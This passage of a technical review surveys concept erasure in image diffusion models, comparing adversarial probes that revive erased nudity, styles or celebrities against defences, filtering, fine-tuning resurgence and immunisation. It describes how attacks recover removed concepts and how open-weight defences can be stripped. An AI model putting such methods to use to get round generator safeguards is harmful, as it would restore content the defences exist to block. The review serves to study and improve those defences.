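The P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk rates for ESD and concept ablation are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues. One is 77%, which is impossible in a test with 50 prompts, so the rates were probably copied rather than independently confirmed.

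AdvUnlearn stopped nearly every search for a text prompt that would bring the removed concept back, but it didn't stop Concept Inversion. STEREO stopped nearly everything except TINA+. The gap between TINA+ and the other probes was even larger when Xiang and colleagues erased a celebrity. TINA+ recovered her from the STEREO model in 94% of cases, while the six other probes did in 0%.

*TINA* calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists, but the objection about learned vectors is stronger here. A learned word in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, while the starting noise has 16,384, as many as the latent of the finished picture. The noise could therefore carry much of the target picture. In theory, a sampler that adds no randomness and takes very small steps is invertible, so nearly every picture has some starting noise that leads to it, whether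 or not the training data included its subject. A better test would check whether the starting noise could plausibly have been drawn at random, and how often TINA+ redraws subjects that the original model never learned.

TINA+'s zero success rate against VisualErase shows that the noise does not always supply the picture. But VisualErase's training deliberately changed the model's predictions for an empty prompt, which are the ones TINA+ uses. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the predictions with a prompt, TINA+ still succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with 2% when they trained only those without one. A zero from TINA+ therefore cannot establish whether the defence removed the style or learned to avoid it for an empty prompt as well.

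## Training the removal to withstand attack

The search programs that bring an erased concept back can also help remove it. A developer runs the search during training, changes the model's weights so that the input it found no longer brings the concept back, and then searches again. This is adversarial training, which researchers had already used to make image classifiers resist small, deliberate changes to pictures.

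### One round of training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, divide the task into two levels. At the inner level, a program looks for the text c* that best revives the concept in the current model:

c* = the c′ that minimises E ‖ e_θ(z_t, c′) − e(z_t, c) ‖²

Here c is the concept's name, e the original denoiser and e_θ the edited one. The text c′ may differ from c in only a few tokens. P4D lowers the same quantity when it attacks a finished model. At the outer level, the program changes the weights θ to lower

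L_ESD(c*) + γ · E ‖ e_θ(z_t, r) − e(z_t, r) ‖²

The first term is ESD's loss, applied to the reviving text instead of the concept's name. The second term, weighted by γ, penalises any change in the model's response to r, an ordinary prompt from a list called the retain set.

In the running example, the original denoiser predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for the concept, and ESD has trained the edited one to predict −0.1 for the concept's name. The search varies a few tokens until the edited denoiser's prediction is close to 0.5 again, say 0.45. With a guidance scale of 7.5, this gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.25 = 2.08, close to the original 2.45, so the picture would probably show the concept. The training step then moves the prediction for these tokens towards −0.1. If the same step moves the prediction for an ordinary prompt from 0.30 to 0.34, the penalty rises by γ × 0.0016, and later steps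 pull the prediction back. Because the weights have changed, the next search may find different tokens.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to resist attack without the penalty, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity fell from 73.2% to 43.5%, but image quality worsened, with the FID rising from 18.2 to 26.5. The unedited model's FID was 16.7.

### Four ways to search and repair

AdvUnlearn, which Zhang and colleagues developed, includes the penalty and trains the text encoder instead of the denoiser. Two later studies suggest that this choice has a large effect. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied AdvUnlearn to the denoiser, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded for 64.8% of nudity prompts. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested the text-encoder version, and the attack succeeded for 21.1%.

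RECE extends UCE's direct calculation to the reviving input. If W₀ is a cross-attention matrix before the edit and W the same matrix afterwards, RECE looks for the vector c′ that minimises

Σ ‖W c′ − W₀ c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

where the sum covers all the edited matrices. The solution is

c′ = (Σ WᵀW + λI)⁻¹ (Σ WᵀW₀) c

RECE then erases c′ in the same way as c and repeats the calculation. In the small UCE example, the edit changed W₀ = (1, 1) to W = (0.18, 1.24), and the output for the erased vector (1, 0) fell from 1 to 0.18. With λ close to zero, the formula gives c′ = (0.11, 0.79), which the edited matrix again maps to 1. This vector is close to (0, 1), which the developer wanted to preserve, so erasing it would do further damage. Such overlaps should be less extreme in real matrices, where a reviving vector has to match many outputs at once.

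STEREO first collects inputs that revive the erased concept, then erases them together. In a run that Xiang and colleagues timed, each of two rounds consisted of 200 erasure updates and 3,000 updates of textual inversion, the technique behind Concept Inversion. A final 200 updates erased the inputs found in both rounds. Receler adds small modules to the denoiser and trains them against adversarial inputs, leaving the denoiser's own weights unchanged.

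Yin and colleagues compared the four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased. The table gives attack success rates as judged by NudeNet, quality scores on ordinary captions, and training times. "No attack" means prompts from ordinary users.

| Method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.34 | 14.05 | – |
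| ESD | 14.0% | 26.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 30.12 | 14.36 | 40 |
| RECE | 15.5% | 13.4% | 64.8% | 65.5% | 30.95 | 14.45 | under 1 |
| Receler | 26.8% | 1.1% | 31.2% | 42.3% | 31.02 | 14.10 | 90 |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 7.8% | 29.6% | 31.0% | 30.23 | 15.70 | 40 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8% | 16.9% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 29.30 | 15.04 | 1,170 |

AdvUnlearn resisted P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk best, but its training took 19.5 hours, nearly 16 of them for the inner search. RECE takes about three seconds but gives little protection against either attack. Receler preserved quality best, but without an attack it let through more nudity than plain ESD.

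Some of the rates come from earlier papers, which Yin and colleagues say used the same settings. That cannot be true of all of them, because the test had 142 prompts and Receler's 31.2% under P4D does not match any whole number of successes (44 would be 31.0% and 45 would be 31.7%). Small differences between methods in the table are therefore unreliable.

### Using meaning to guide the search

The inner search takes a lot of computation because it lowers an average over noise levels and random noise. Estimating that average well requires many samples at every step, and each sample requires running the denoiser. Yin and colleagues measured the effect of using fewer samples by scoring how well pictures made from the reviving inputs matched the concept. The average CLIP score was 26.22 with 100 samples over ten steps, 24.97 with one new sample per step, as in AdvUnlearn, and 23.79 with a single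 sample for the whole search.

Their own method, S-GRACE, uses a single sample and adds a second term to the search:

‖ e − e_θ(z_t, c*) ‖² + λ · (1 − sim(T(c), T(c*)))

T is the original text encoder and sim is cosine similarity. The added term keeps the reviving input close in meaning to the concept, so one unlucky sample is less likely to misdirect the search. Adding it raised the average score from 23.79 to 24.73.

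The outer step trains only the text encoder, T_θ, to lower

[1 + sim(T(c), T_θ(c*))] + α · [1 − sim(T(c*), T_θ(c*))] + β · ‖T(a) − T_θ(a)‖²

The first term moves the reviving input away from the concept. The second stops it from moving too far, so that it takes on a related meaning instead of an arbitrary one. The third preserves the vectors of anchor words a, which are chosen using a language model because they often appear alongside the concept. Training takes four minutes.

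| Version of S-GRACE | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.7% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| No meaning term in the search (λ = 0) | 73.9% | 31.23 | 13.36 |
| No limit on how far the input moves (α = 0) | 0% | 16.04 | 91.12 |
| No anchor words (β = 0) | 0% | 16.70 | 87.27 |

The zeros come from models that could no longer draw coherent pictures, which Yin and colleagues call "trivially robust".

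The complete version also lowered P4D's success rate to 14.8% and Ring-A-Bell's to 5.6%. It did much worse on broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded for 37.6% of prompts when the erased concept was violence and for 73.5% when it was illegal activity. The inner search never found inputs that represented either concept well, so the outer step had little to erase.

The edited text encoder gives less protection in other generators. With this encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 22.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 44.0% on DreamShaper, a model users derived from Stable Diffusion.

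The main results leave out Concept Inversion. An appendix reports that it succeeded in 59.9% of cases against S-GRACE, 57.8% against AdvUnlearn and 5.6% against STEREO. Yin and colleagues did not test any probe that works without text.

### Choosing a better target

Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier methods to the choice of which predictions the model learns to move away from. In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" lead to similar noise predictions, but the predictions for "sexual" and "erotic" are quite different. ESD pushes the model away from its prediction for only one of these words, which leaves its predictions for the others largely intact.

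AEGIS replaces that word with a learned vector c′, the adversarial erasure target. The program updates c′ to lower

‖ e(z_t, c′) − e_θ(z_t, c) ‖² + ‖ e(z_t, c′) − e(z_t, c) ‖²

The original model's prediction for c′ therefore stays close to both models' predictions for the concept's name. Li and colleagues argue that this places c′ near the centre of the group of related words. Training then uses ESD's target with c′ in place of the name, and applies it to adversarial inputs as AdvUnlearn does.

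AEGIS also does without a retain set. Its penalty is ½‖θ − θ₀‖², which discourages any departure from the original weights θ₀ and has the gradient g_r = θ − θ₀. If g_e is the gradient of the erasure loss, the program follows

ĝ = g_e − ω · (g_e · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

when g_e · g_r is negative, and g_e alone otherwise. Suppose that the second of two weights has already moved by 1, so g_r = (0, 1), and that g_e = (2, −1). Since training subtracts the gradient, g_e would push the second weight further from its original value. With ω = 1, the formula gives ĝ = (2, 0), so only the first weight changes. With ω = 0.5, it gives (2, −0.5), and the second weight moves half as far as it would have. The program starts with ω = 0 and can raise it as training goes on, so erasure has priority at the beginning.

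The table shows Li and colleagues' results for nudity. They used every method to train the denoiser, so the AdvUnlearn row does not show results for its usual version, which trains the text encoder.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 0.311 | 16.70 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 0.302 | 18.18 |
| RECE | 87.3% | 72.5% | 13.4% | 0.294 | 17.61 |
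| Receler | 65.5% | 64.8% | 20.4% | 0.297 | 17.26 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 0.290 | 19.34 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 0.286 | 18.27 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0.303 | 17.43 |

Most of AEGIS's resistance comes from the new target. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 52.1%. Without the gradient adjustment, the rate was 26.2% and the FID rose to 19.84. AEGIS was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the attack success rate was 26.8%, but it still did better than the other methods tested on that model.

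AEGIS's advantage over STEREO is less certain than the table suggests. For Van Gogh's style, Li and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO for 30% of prompts and against AEGIS for 12%. Two other studies, by Yin and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues, measured 0% for STEREO. All three studies measured similar rates for ESD (36%, 36% and 32%), so the attack was probably about equally strong in each, and the STEREO model in the *AEGIS* study may have been unusually weak. The *AEGIS* study's main results include neither Concept Inversion nor a text-free probe.

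### Training on pairs of pictures

VisualErase, by Xiang and colleagues, trains on pairs of pictures and has no inner search. In each pair, one picture shows the concept and the other is a copy from which an image editor has removed it. For Van Gogh's style, the copies are realistic versions of the same scenes. For a celebrity, they show an invented face with the same pose and lighting. For nudity, the editor adds clothing.

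The program mixes noise into the latent of the first picture and calculates which noise prediction would lead to the second:

target = (z_t − √(a_t) · z_ref) / √(1 − a_t)

where z_ref is the latent of the edited copy. For example, let a_t be 0.64, and let one number in the latent be 1.0 in the original picture and 0.25 in the copy. With noise of 0.5, z_t is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.25) / 0.6 = 1.5. Subtracting that prediction gives (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.5) / 0.8 = 0.25, the value in the copy.

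The denoiser learns this target both for the picture's caption and for an empty prompt. A further term makes it treat the edited copies as the original model would. When removing Van Gogh's style, adding this term lowered the FID from 22.0 to 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model and 15.8 for STEREO. Training took 14.2 minutes, compared with 30.0 for STEREO on the same hardware. Neither figure includes the time to prepare pictures.

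The nudity results depend heavily on the evaluator. Xiang and colleagues considered NudeNet unreliable because it flagged male torsos, blurred areas and armour. They built a stricter evaluator that combines NudeNet with two questions to a vision-language model and counts only clearly recognisable anatomy. Each cell in the table gives NudeNet's rate, then the stricter evaluator's.

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA+ |
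|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% / 39.8% | 32.4% / 3.5% | 100% / 42.4% |
| ESD | 76.1% / 5.6% | 74.7% / 46.5% | 86.4% / 39.0% |
| RECE | 63.4% / 2.1% | 66.9% / 21.8% | 93.2% / 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% / 0.7% | 76.8% / 49.3% | 92.4% / 44.9% |
| STEREO | 25.4% / 0% | 16.9% / 0.7% | 97.5% / 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 19.5% / 0% |

When measured with NudeNet, VisualErase was slightly worse than AdvUnlearn and STEREO against UnlearnDiffAtk. With the stricter evaluator, all three scored at or near zero. VisualErase had a large advantage against TINA+ with both evaluators.

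Xiang and colleagues chose the stricter evaluator's thresholds on 83 labelled pictures, where it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 that showed nudity. They report no results on a separate labelled set. The numbers of prompts also seem to differ between VisualErase and ESD. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases for VisualErase under UnlearnDiffAtk, but ESD's 76.1% fits 108 of 142 and no whole number out of 118.

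The study's seven attacks include two more text-based ones, PEZ and MMA-Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues did not try to restore the concept by fine-tuning, and they did not design an attack specifically for VisualErase.

### Testing a defence on relatives of its training attack

All of these comparisons use P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which are closely related to each other and to the searches used in training. Yin and colleagues note that the two attacks share "similar procedures and underlying principles". S-GRACE's inner search lowers the same kind of prediction error as UnlearnDiffAtk, and the inner searches of AdvUnlearn and AEGIS have the same objective as P4D. A low attack success rate against them therefore shows that training worked against the kind of input it used, but is weaker evidence about other kinds.

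The results fit this pattern. AdvUnlearn trains on changes to a few tokens. With NudeNet as the detector, UnlearnDiffAtk, which also searches over tokens, succeeded against it for 23.2% of prompts, while Concept Inversion, which learns a free vector, succeeded in 76.8% of cases. STEREO trains on such vectors and resisted Concept Inversion much better than AdvUnlearn did, but TINA+, which uses no text, almost always succeeded against it.

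A defence can also fail because it was trained against too weak a search, even when the attack uses the same kind of input. S-GRACE, like STEREO, trains on free vectors, yet Concept Inversion succeeded against it in about 60% of cases. S-GRACE's search takes ten steps with a single sample, whereas STEREO's takes 3,000 updates per round.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack after training has finished. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are partly adaptive because they compute gradients through the finished model. Ring-A-Bell is not, because it never uses the edited weights. A fully adaptive test would also choose the objective and the kind of input to suit the defence. For AEGIS, that means at least a long search over free vectors. For VisualErase, which trains on captions and the empty prompt, it could mean searching for a prompt vector and a starting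 noise together.

The attacker also needs enough computing time, which a tester can check by lengthening the search until the success rate stops rising. The rate was still rising when Yang and colleagues doubled the length of their attack on GuardT2I. The attack should also work well on an undefended model. In the stricter evaluation by Xiang and colleagues, Concept Inversion succeeded in only 3.5% of cases on the unedited model, so VisualErase's 0% under the same attack is weak evidence of resistance.

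When a model's weights are open, the test should also account for users changing the program around the model. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE leave the denoiser as it was, so a user can undo them by putting back the original text encoder. Receler's modules are separate from the original weights, so a user can remove them. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) excludes methods with removable parts from its comparison for this reason. All three defences stay in place when a company runs the model on its own servers.

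### Damage to related concepts

Most of these studies measure side effects by FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions. These scores reveal severe damage but may miss smaller losses. After S-GRACE erased Van Gogh's style, the FID was 13.87, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.05, but this does not show whether the model could still imitate his contemporaries' styles. STEREO's scores also look close to normal, although Lu and colleagues found it among the most damaging methods for unrelated concepts.

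Chatthee and colleagues argue that the hardest concepts to preserve are those most similar to the erased one, such as Will Smith when the developer erases Barack Obama. They attribute this difficulty more to the outer step, which erases the concept, than to the search for attacks. Methods like STEREO took their erasure losses from earlier work, and these losses either set no limit on how far the concept moves or map it to a fixed replacement that may be far from the original. In both cases, the weights change more than necessary.

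Their alternative sets a limit in each direction. Let p be the erased concept's vector, g that of a broader concept such as "person", and W₀ and W a cross-attention matrix before and after training. Two losses apply:

push = max(0, sim(Wp, W₀p) − m₁)

pull = max(0, m₂ − sim(Wp, W₀g) / sim(W₀p, W₀g))

The push loss falls to zero once the output for the concept is different enough from the original. The pull loss requires the concept to keep at least a fraction m₂ of its original similarity to the broader concept. If m₂ is 0.8, a concept that starts with a similarity of 0.9 must stay above 0.72, and one that starts at 0.4 must stay above 0.32. A fixed threshold would be too strict for the second concept or too lenient for the first.

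Chatthee and colleagues tested preservation on 50 celebrities and 50 artistic styles that they had kept out of training. For celebrities, styles and commercial characters or products, they report a better balance between erasure and preservation than ESD, UCE, STEREO and several other methods. For nudity, their method was about equal to DUO, which trains the model on preferences between pictures. They had no agreed set of related concepts for nudity, so that comparison covers only ordinary captions. Their training does not search for inputs that revive the erased concept. They suggest using their losses as the erasure step of a method like STEREO, which might keep STEREO's resistance to attack while doing less damage.

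*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* addresses the same problem by intervening on as few prompts as possible. The paper warns that erasing nudity can make a model worse at drawing people, and that a penalty based on a short list of prompts may introduce new biases. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the text encoder, lists the features linked to the target concept, and drops any that ordinary concepts also activate. It then suppresses the remaining features only in prompts that appear to contain the target. In a test with 50 erased celebrities, the measure used to recognise such prompts clearly separated those naming the erased celebrities from those about other celebrities, artistic styles and ordinary captions.

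This selectivity should reduce side effects, but it makes the defence work much like a prompt filter. If an adversarial prompt does not resemble the target closely enough, its vectors pass through unchanged to a denoiser that can still draw the concept. The paper reports that the method resists existing adversarial prompts. An adaptive test would have to search for prompts that avoid recognition and still produce the concept.

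## Filtering the training data, and what fine-tuning undoes

Concept erasure works on a model that has already learned the unwanted concept, and the probes described earlier often recover it. Data filtering removes pictures of the concept before training, so that the model never learns it. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that other researchers have called filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities.

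The developer has to choose what to filter before training starts, and correcting a mistake means training again. According to *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark of erasure methods, full retraining on curated data is expensive and often ineffective. Filtering can also weaken safeguards such as Safe Latent Diffusion, which rely on what the model has learned about unsafe content.

### Concepts that a model can combine

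A generator can draw an otter playing a violin even if no training picture showed the two together, because it learned otters and violins separately. Removing only the pictures of otters with violins would therefore do little to prevent that image. A developer would have to remove every picture of an otter or every picture of a violin, including those that show only one of the two.

A very broad filter can work, but it makes the model much less useful. Creţu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nichol and colleagues removed all pictures of people from the training data and then could not get the model to draw people, even in harmless scenes.

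The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.x used a narrower filter. They left out pictures in LAION's dataset that LAION had scored highly for explicit content. Later studies showed that the models could still generate sexually explicit pictures, and version 2.1 often did so in tests by Meng and colleagues. Some explicit pictures may have had low scores, or the models may have combined what they learned from milder ones. Creţu and colleagues argue that such failures are hard to explain because the developers never defined precisely which concept they were filtering or what would count as success.

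### A test with a harmless stand-in

Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, because a model trained on both might combine them. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations. Creţu and colleagues found no earlier study of whether this filtering works. For ethical and legal reasons, they tested it with a harmless stand-in, a picture of a child wearing glasses.

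They first compared more than 20 automated detectors, some for pictures and others for captions. The best detector found 94% of the target images. If 5% of the pictures in a typical dataset of two billion show the target, the detector would miss 6 million of them.

The experimenters then trained denoisers from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets, reusing the text encoder and autoencoder from existing models, as is usual. Human raters judged the generated pictures.

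With filtering, obtaining the stand-in took only a few more requests. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to models with open weights. Even perfect filtering would not protect an open model, because fine-tuning can teach it the missing concept.

The filtered models were also worse at drawing related harmless subjects, such as playgrounds, or young women when the prompt said "woman" or "mother". A stand-in cannot show exactly how hard it would be to obtain the content it represents, but it does show that images the detector misses and the model's ability to combine concepts weaken the filter.

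### Counting requests

Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of requests a person needs to be fairly sure of getting the target. Let r be the chance that one request succeeds. If requests are independent, the measure is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ a

where a is the chosen probability of at least one success. Take a neutral concept, such as an otter, and a = 0.95. If r is 0.2, the person needs 14 requests, and if r is 0.01, 299. For small r, the answer is close to 3/r, so halving the chance of success roughly doubles the number of requests.

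A company that runs a closed model can use this number, because it sees every request and can limit or suspend an account. Other safeguards also raise the number. If r is 0.2 and an image filter has an independent 90% chance of stopping each target picture, the chance of success per request falls to 0.02 and n rises from 14 to 149. Over those 149 requests, the filter would stop about 27 target pictures on average, which gives the company plenty of warning. But r depends on the prompts, so a measured n applies only to the prompts the testers tried, and someone with better prompts would need fewer requests.

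With open weights, nobody counts the requests. The total time a person needs is

t₁ + t₂ · n

where t₁ is the time to adapt the model and t₂ the time to generate and check one picture. A person who runs the model at home can generate 299 pictures without anyone noticing, so a large n is only a minor obstacle. Fine-tuning can also raise r, which makes n small again. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that a defence for open weights should make t₁ comparable to the time it takes to train a model from scratch. Existing fine-tuning techniques are far cheaper than that. The same concern applies to a closed service that lets customers fine-tune its model.

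### Erased concepts that return by accident

Fine-tuning can also bring back an erased concept unintentionally. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts with seven methods, fine-tuned the models on other pictures from the same general area, and tested them again. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on other randomly chosen celebrities.

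SDD trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to an empty prompt. EraseDiff fine-tunes the model with a two-level objective. SHS, like SalUn, changes the weights that influence the concept most.

The table shows how often the erased content appeared with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects were cars, ships and birds, erased together. For unsafe content, which included violence and self-harm, the figures show the share of pictures that the Q16 classifier flagged.

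| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% | – | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
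| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

Harmless fine-tuning undid most of ESD's and EraseDiff's work. UCE held up best on celebrities and objects. Its steady result on unsafe content means little, because two-thirds of the pictures were already unsafe before the fine-tuning. SalUn's small change on objects has the same explanation. The paper's text describes a modest return for MACE on all four tasks, but its figure for objects fell slightly. (The fourth task was erasing Iron Man, who came back in 37% of pictures with EraseDiff and in none with UCE.)

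Suriyakumar and colleagues found that erased concepts did not return when they fine-tuned UCE models with a LoRA adapter, and returned only a little when they fine-tuned all the weights. They think UCE holds up because it edits only the cross-attention layers and maps the concept directly to a replacement such as "a person". Yet in Lu and colleagues' tests, UCE was the erasure method most easily defeated by textual inversion, so an erasure can survive ordinary fine-tuning and still fail against a deliberate search for an input that recovers the concept.

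UCE also showed some of this problem. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD sometimes produced an erased object when the prompt named a different one, such as a car for an aeroplane prompt. A little training could be enough to bring a concept back, as happened after 20 fine-tuning steps in a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities. With ESD, the effect grew stronger as the number of erased concepts increased, but the other methods showed no such trend.

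George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) found the same instability in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They fine-tuned each erased model on ten related concepts in turn, such as tennis balls and golf tees for a model with golf balls erased. They generated the training pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that showed the erased concept. The next table gives the classifier's recognition rate before and after all ten rounds.

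| Method | Golf ball | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% / 54% | 8% / 44% | 24% / 73% |
| SalUn | 0% / 46% | 15% / 70% | – |
| UCE | 1% / 11% | 31% / 53% | – |
| MACE | 0% / 15% | – | 16% / 70% |
| Receler | 0% / 4% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 61% |

*The Illusion of Unlearning* lists MACE and Receler as resistant for nudity, even though their recognition rates were 70% and 61%. The study counts a concept as revived only if the recognition rate is at least 30% and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. Both models met the first condition, but their CLIP scores were too low to meet the second.

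### Why unrelated pictures matter

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified, linear denoiser, in which the erased concept is a set of directions that the erasure has blanked out. Fine-tuning on other pictures moves the weights in directions that are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the erased ones. If the erased direction is (1, 0) and the new training pushes along (0.6, 0.8), every unit of movement includes 0.6 units in the erased direction.

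The size of the effect also depends on the fine-tuning pictures. In the linear model, the lower limit on the movement is proportional to

1 / (a_t · λ + 1 − a_t)

where a_t is the noise setting from the noising formula and λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures in the erased directions. With a_t = 0.64, this is 1 if λ = 1 and about 2.8 if λ = 0. The weights can therefore move furthest where the new pictures vary least, since nothing in those pictures holds them in place.

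Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap between the fine-tuning directions and the erased ones makes some resurgence inevitable, but their formula does not prove this. Its lower limit on resurgence depends on the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the erased ones. When fine-tuning covers more directions than the erased concept does, that overlap is zero, and so is the limit. The researchers also acknowledge that the analysis may not extend to real, nonlinear models.

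A model trained on perfectly filtered data should not have this problem, because fine-tuning on unrelated pictures cannot restore a concept the model never learned. This gives filtering an advantage over erasure for developers whose customers fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes, but filtering does not stop anyone from deliberately teaching the model the concept.

### Hardening an erased model

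Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train an erased model a little further to make accidental revival less likely. Their program first records the denoiser's activations for things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs in the case of a golf ball. During the extra training, it removes from each gradient g the part that lies along these activations:

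g′ = g − gP

Here P is the matrix that projects onto the recorded directions, much like the one SAFREE applies to prompt vectors. The procedure takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence. Meta-Unlearning simulates later fine-tuning and makes related harmless concepts break down if someone tries to make the model relearn the erased one.

In a ten-round test like that of George and colleagues, Van Gogh's style no longer returned to an ESD-u model that had the extra training. The peak recognition rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold for revival. Golf balls returned in the fourth round instead of the first. When the program used other sports balls in place of pearls and eggs, golf balls returned in the second round, so visual likeness mattered more than shared category. With ESD-x, golf balls returned in the fourth round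 with or without the extra training.

Aladawi and colleagues claim that later fine-tuning cannot undo their method's erasure. The results for golf balls contradict this, and the mathematics does not support it either, because the projection limits only the developer's own extra training, while later users fine-tune with ordinary gradients.

UCE's results also depend heavily on the set-up. In this study, a model edited with UCE to erase golf balls still generated them in 80% of images before any fine-tuning, compared with 1% in the study by George and colleagues.

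### Making deliberate relearning harder

Model immunisation tries to make a model hard to fine-tune for a chosen purpose. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, introduced it for image generators, and Kim and Qi class it as a preventive form of fine-tuning. Before releasing the weights θ, the developer solves

max over θ of L(θ, φ*), where φ* = the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

L is the fine-tuning loss on pictures of the unwanted concept, and φ is the set of weights that fine-tuning changes. The inner level simulates the attack by fine-tuning the model. The outer level then changes the released weights so that L stays high even after that fine-tuning. This resembles adversarial training, except that the inner level changes weights instead of searching for prompts.

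Running the inner training to its end every round would take too long, so IMMA uses a single gradient step instead. That step is still necessary, because when Zheng and Yeh raised the loss without it, the model also produced poor pictures after fine-tuning on other concepts.

IMMA was tested on models from which ESD had erased one of ten objects. A classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of pictures before fine-tuning and in 45.5% after brief relearning. With IMMA, relearning raised the rate only to 2.2%. But IMMA also substantially reduced recognition of the other nine objects, from 70.6% to 49.3%. The benefit was smaller for nudity. After relearning, models without IMMA produced 60% fewer detections than the original model, and models with IMMA produced 80% fewer.

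These figures come from a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so they show that relearning became slower. They don't measure t₁, the time a determined person would need, which is what matters for open weights.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) analyses when immunisation is possible. The condition number is the ratio of a loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest, and gradient training is slow when this ratio is large. For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²) has a condition number of 100. Steps must be small to remain stable in x. With a step size of 0.01, y shrinks by only 1% per step and is still at 37% of its starting value after 100 steps. The method tries to make the condition number large for the harmful task but not for others. For linear models, whether it can do so depends on the angle between the main directions of the harmful data and those of the original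 training data. The paper's experiments with deep networks used image classifiers, so they do not show that the method would protect a generator.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which is mainly about language models, argues that a large condition number is also not enough. In the same example, training that starts at x = 1 and y = 1 has an initial loss of 50.5. One step takes x to 0 and y to 0.99 and reduces the loss to 0.49, so nearly all of the learning happens in that step despite the condition number of 100. The paper therefore proposes placing the released weights on a plateau, where the gradients of the harmful task are also small.

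### When fine-tuning differs from the rehearsal

Later methods for image generators are meant to broaden IMMA's protection. MIMA immunises a model against several concepts at once, and CLAMP is designed to keep even long fine-tuning ineffective. *GIFT* (2025) is not tied to one fine-tuning technique. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and a condition-number method under conditions the defender had not prepared for.

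They used the similarity gap ratio from the *IMMA* paper:

SGR = 100 · (U_original − U_immunised) / U_original

For image generators, U measures how closely a fine-tuned model's pictures resemble reference pictures of the unwanted concept. If the original model reaches a similarity of 0.60 and the immunised one 0.48, the ratio is 20. Zero means no protection, and a negative value means the immunised model learned the concept better than the original. A ratio of 20 is limited protection, because the immunised model still reaches 80% of the original's similarity.

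When the fine-tuning matched the rehearsal, IMMA scored between 17.6 and 23.6 for five artists' styles. Every change to those conditions in the main tests lowered the score for every artist, in one case to −1.5. MIMA's average score over four groups of artists fell from 20.8 to −5.3 in the worst case. CLAMP did better for some styles. Its score for one artist started at 37.2 and never fell below 16.9 in the main tests. In three of eight tests on image classifiers, immunised models learned the unwanted task slightly better than the originals.

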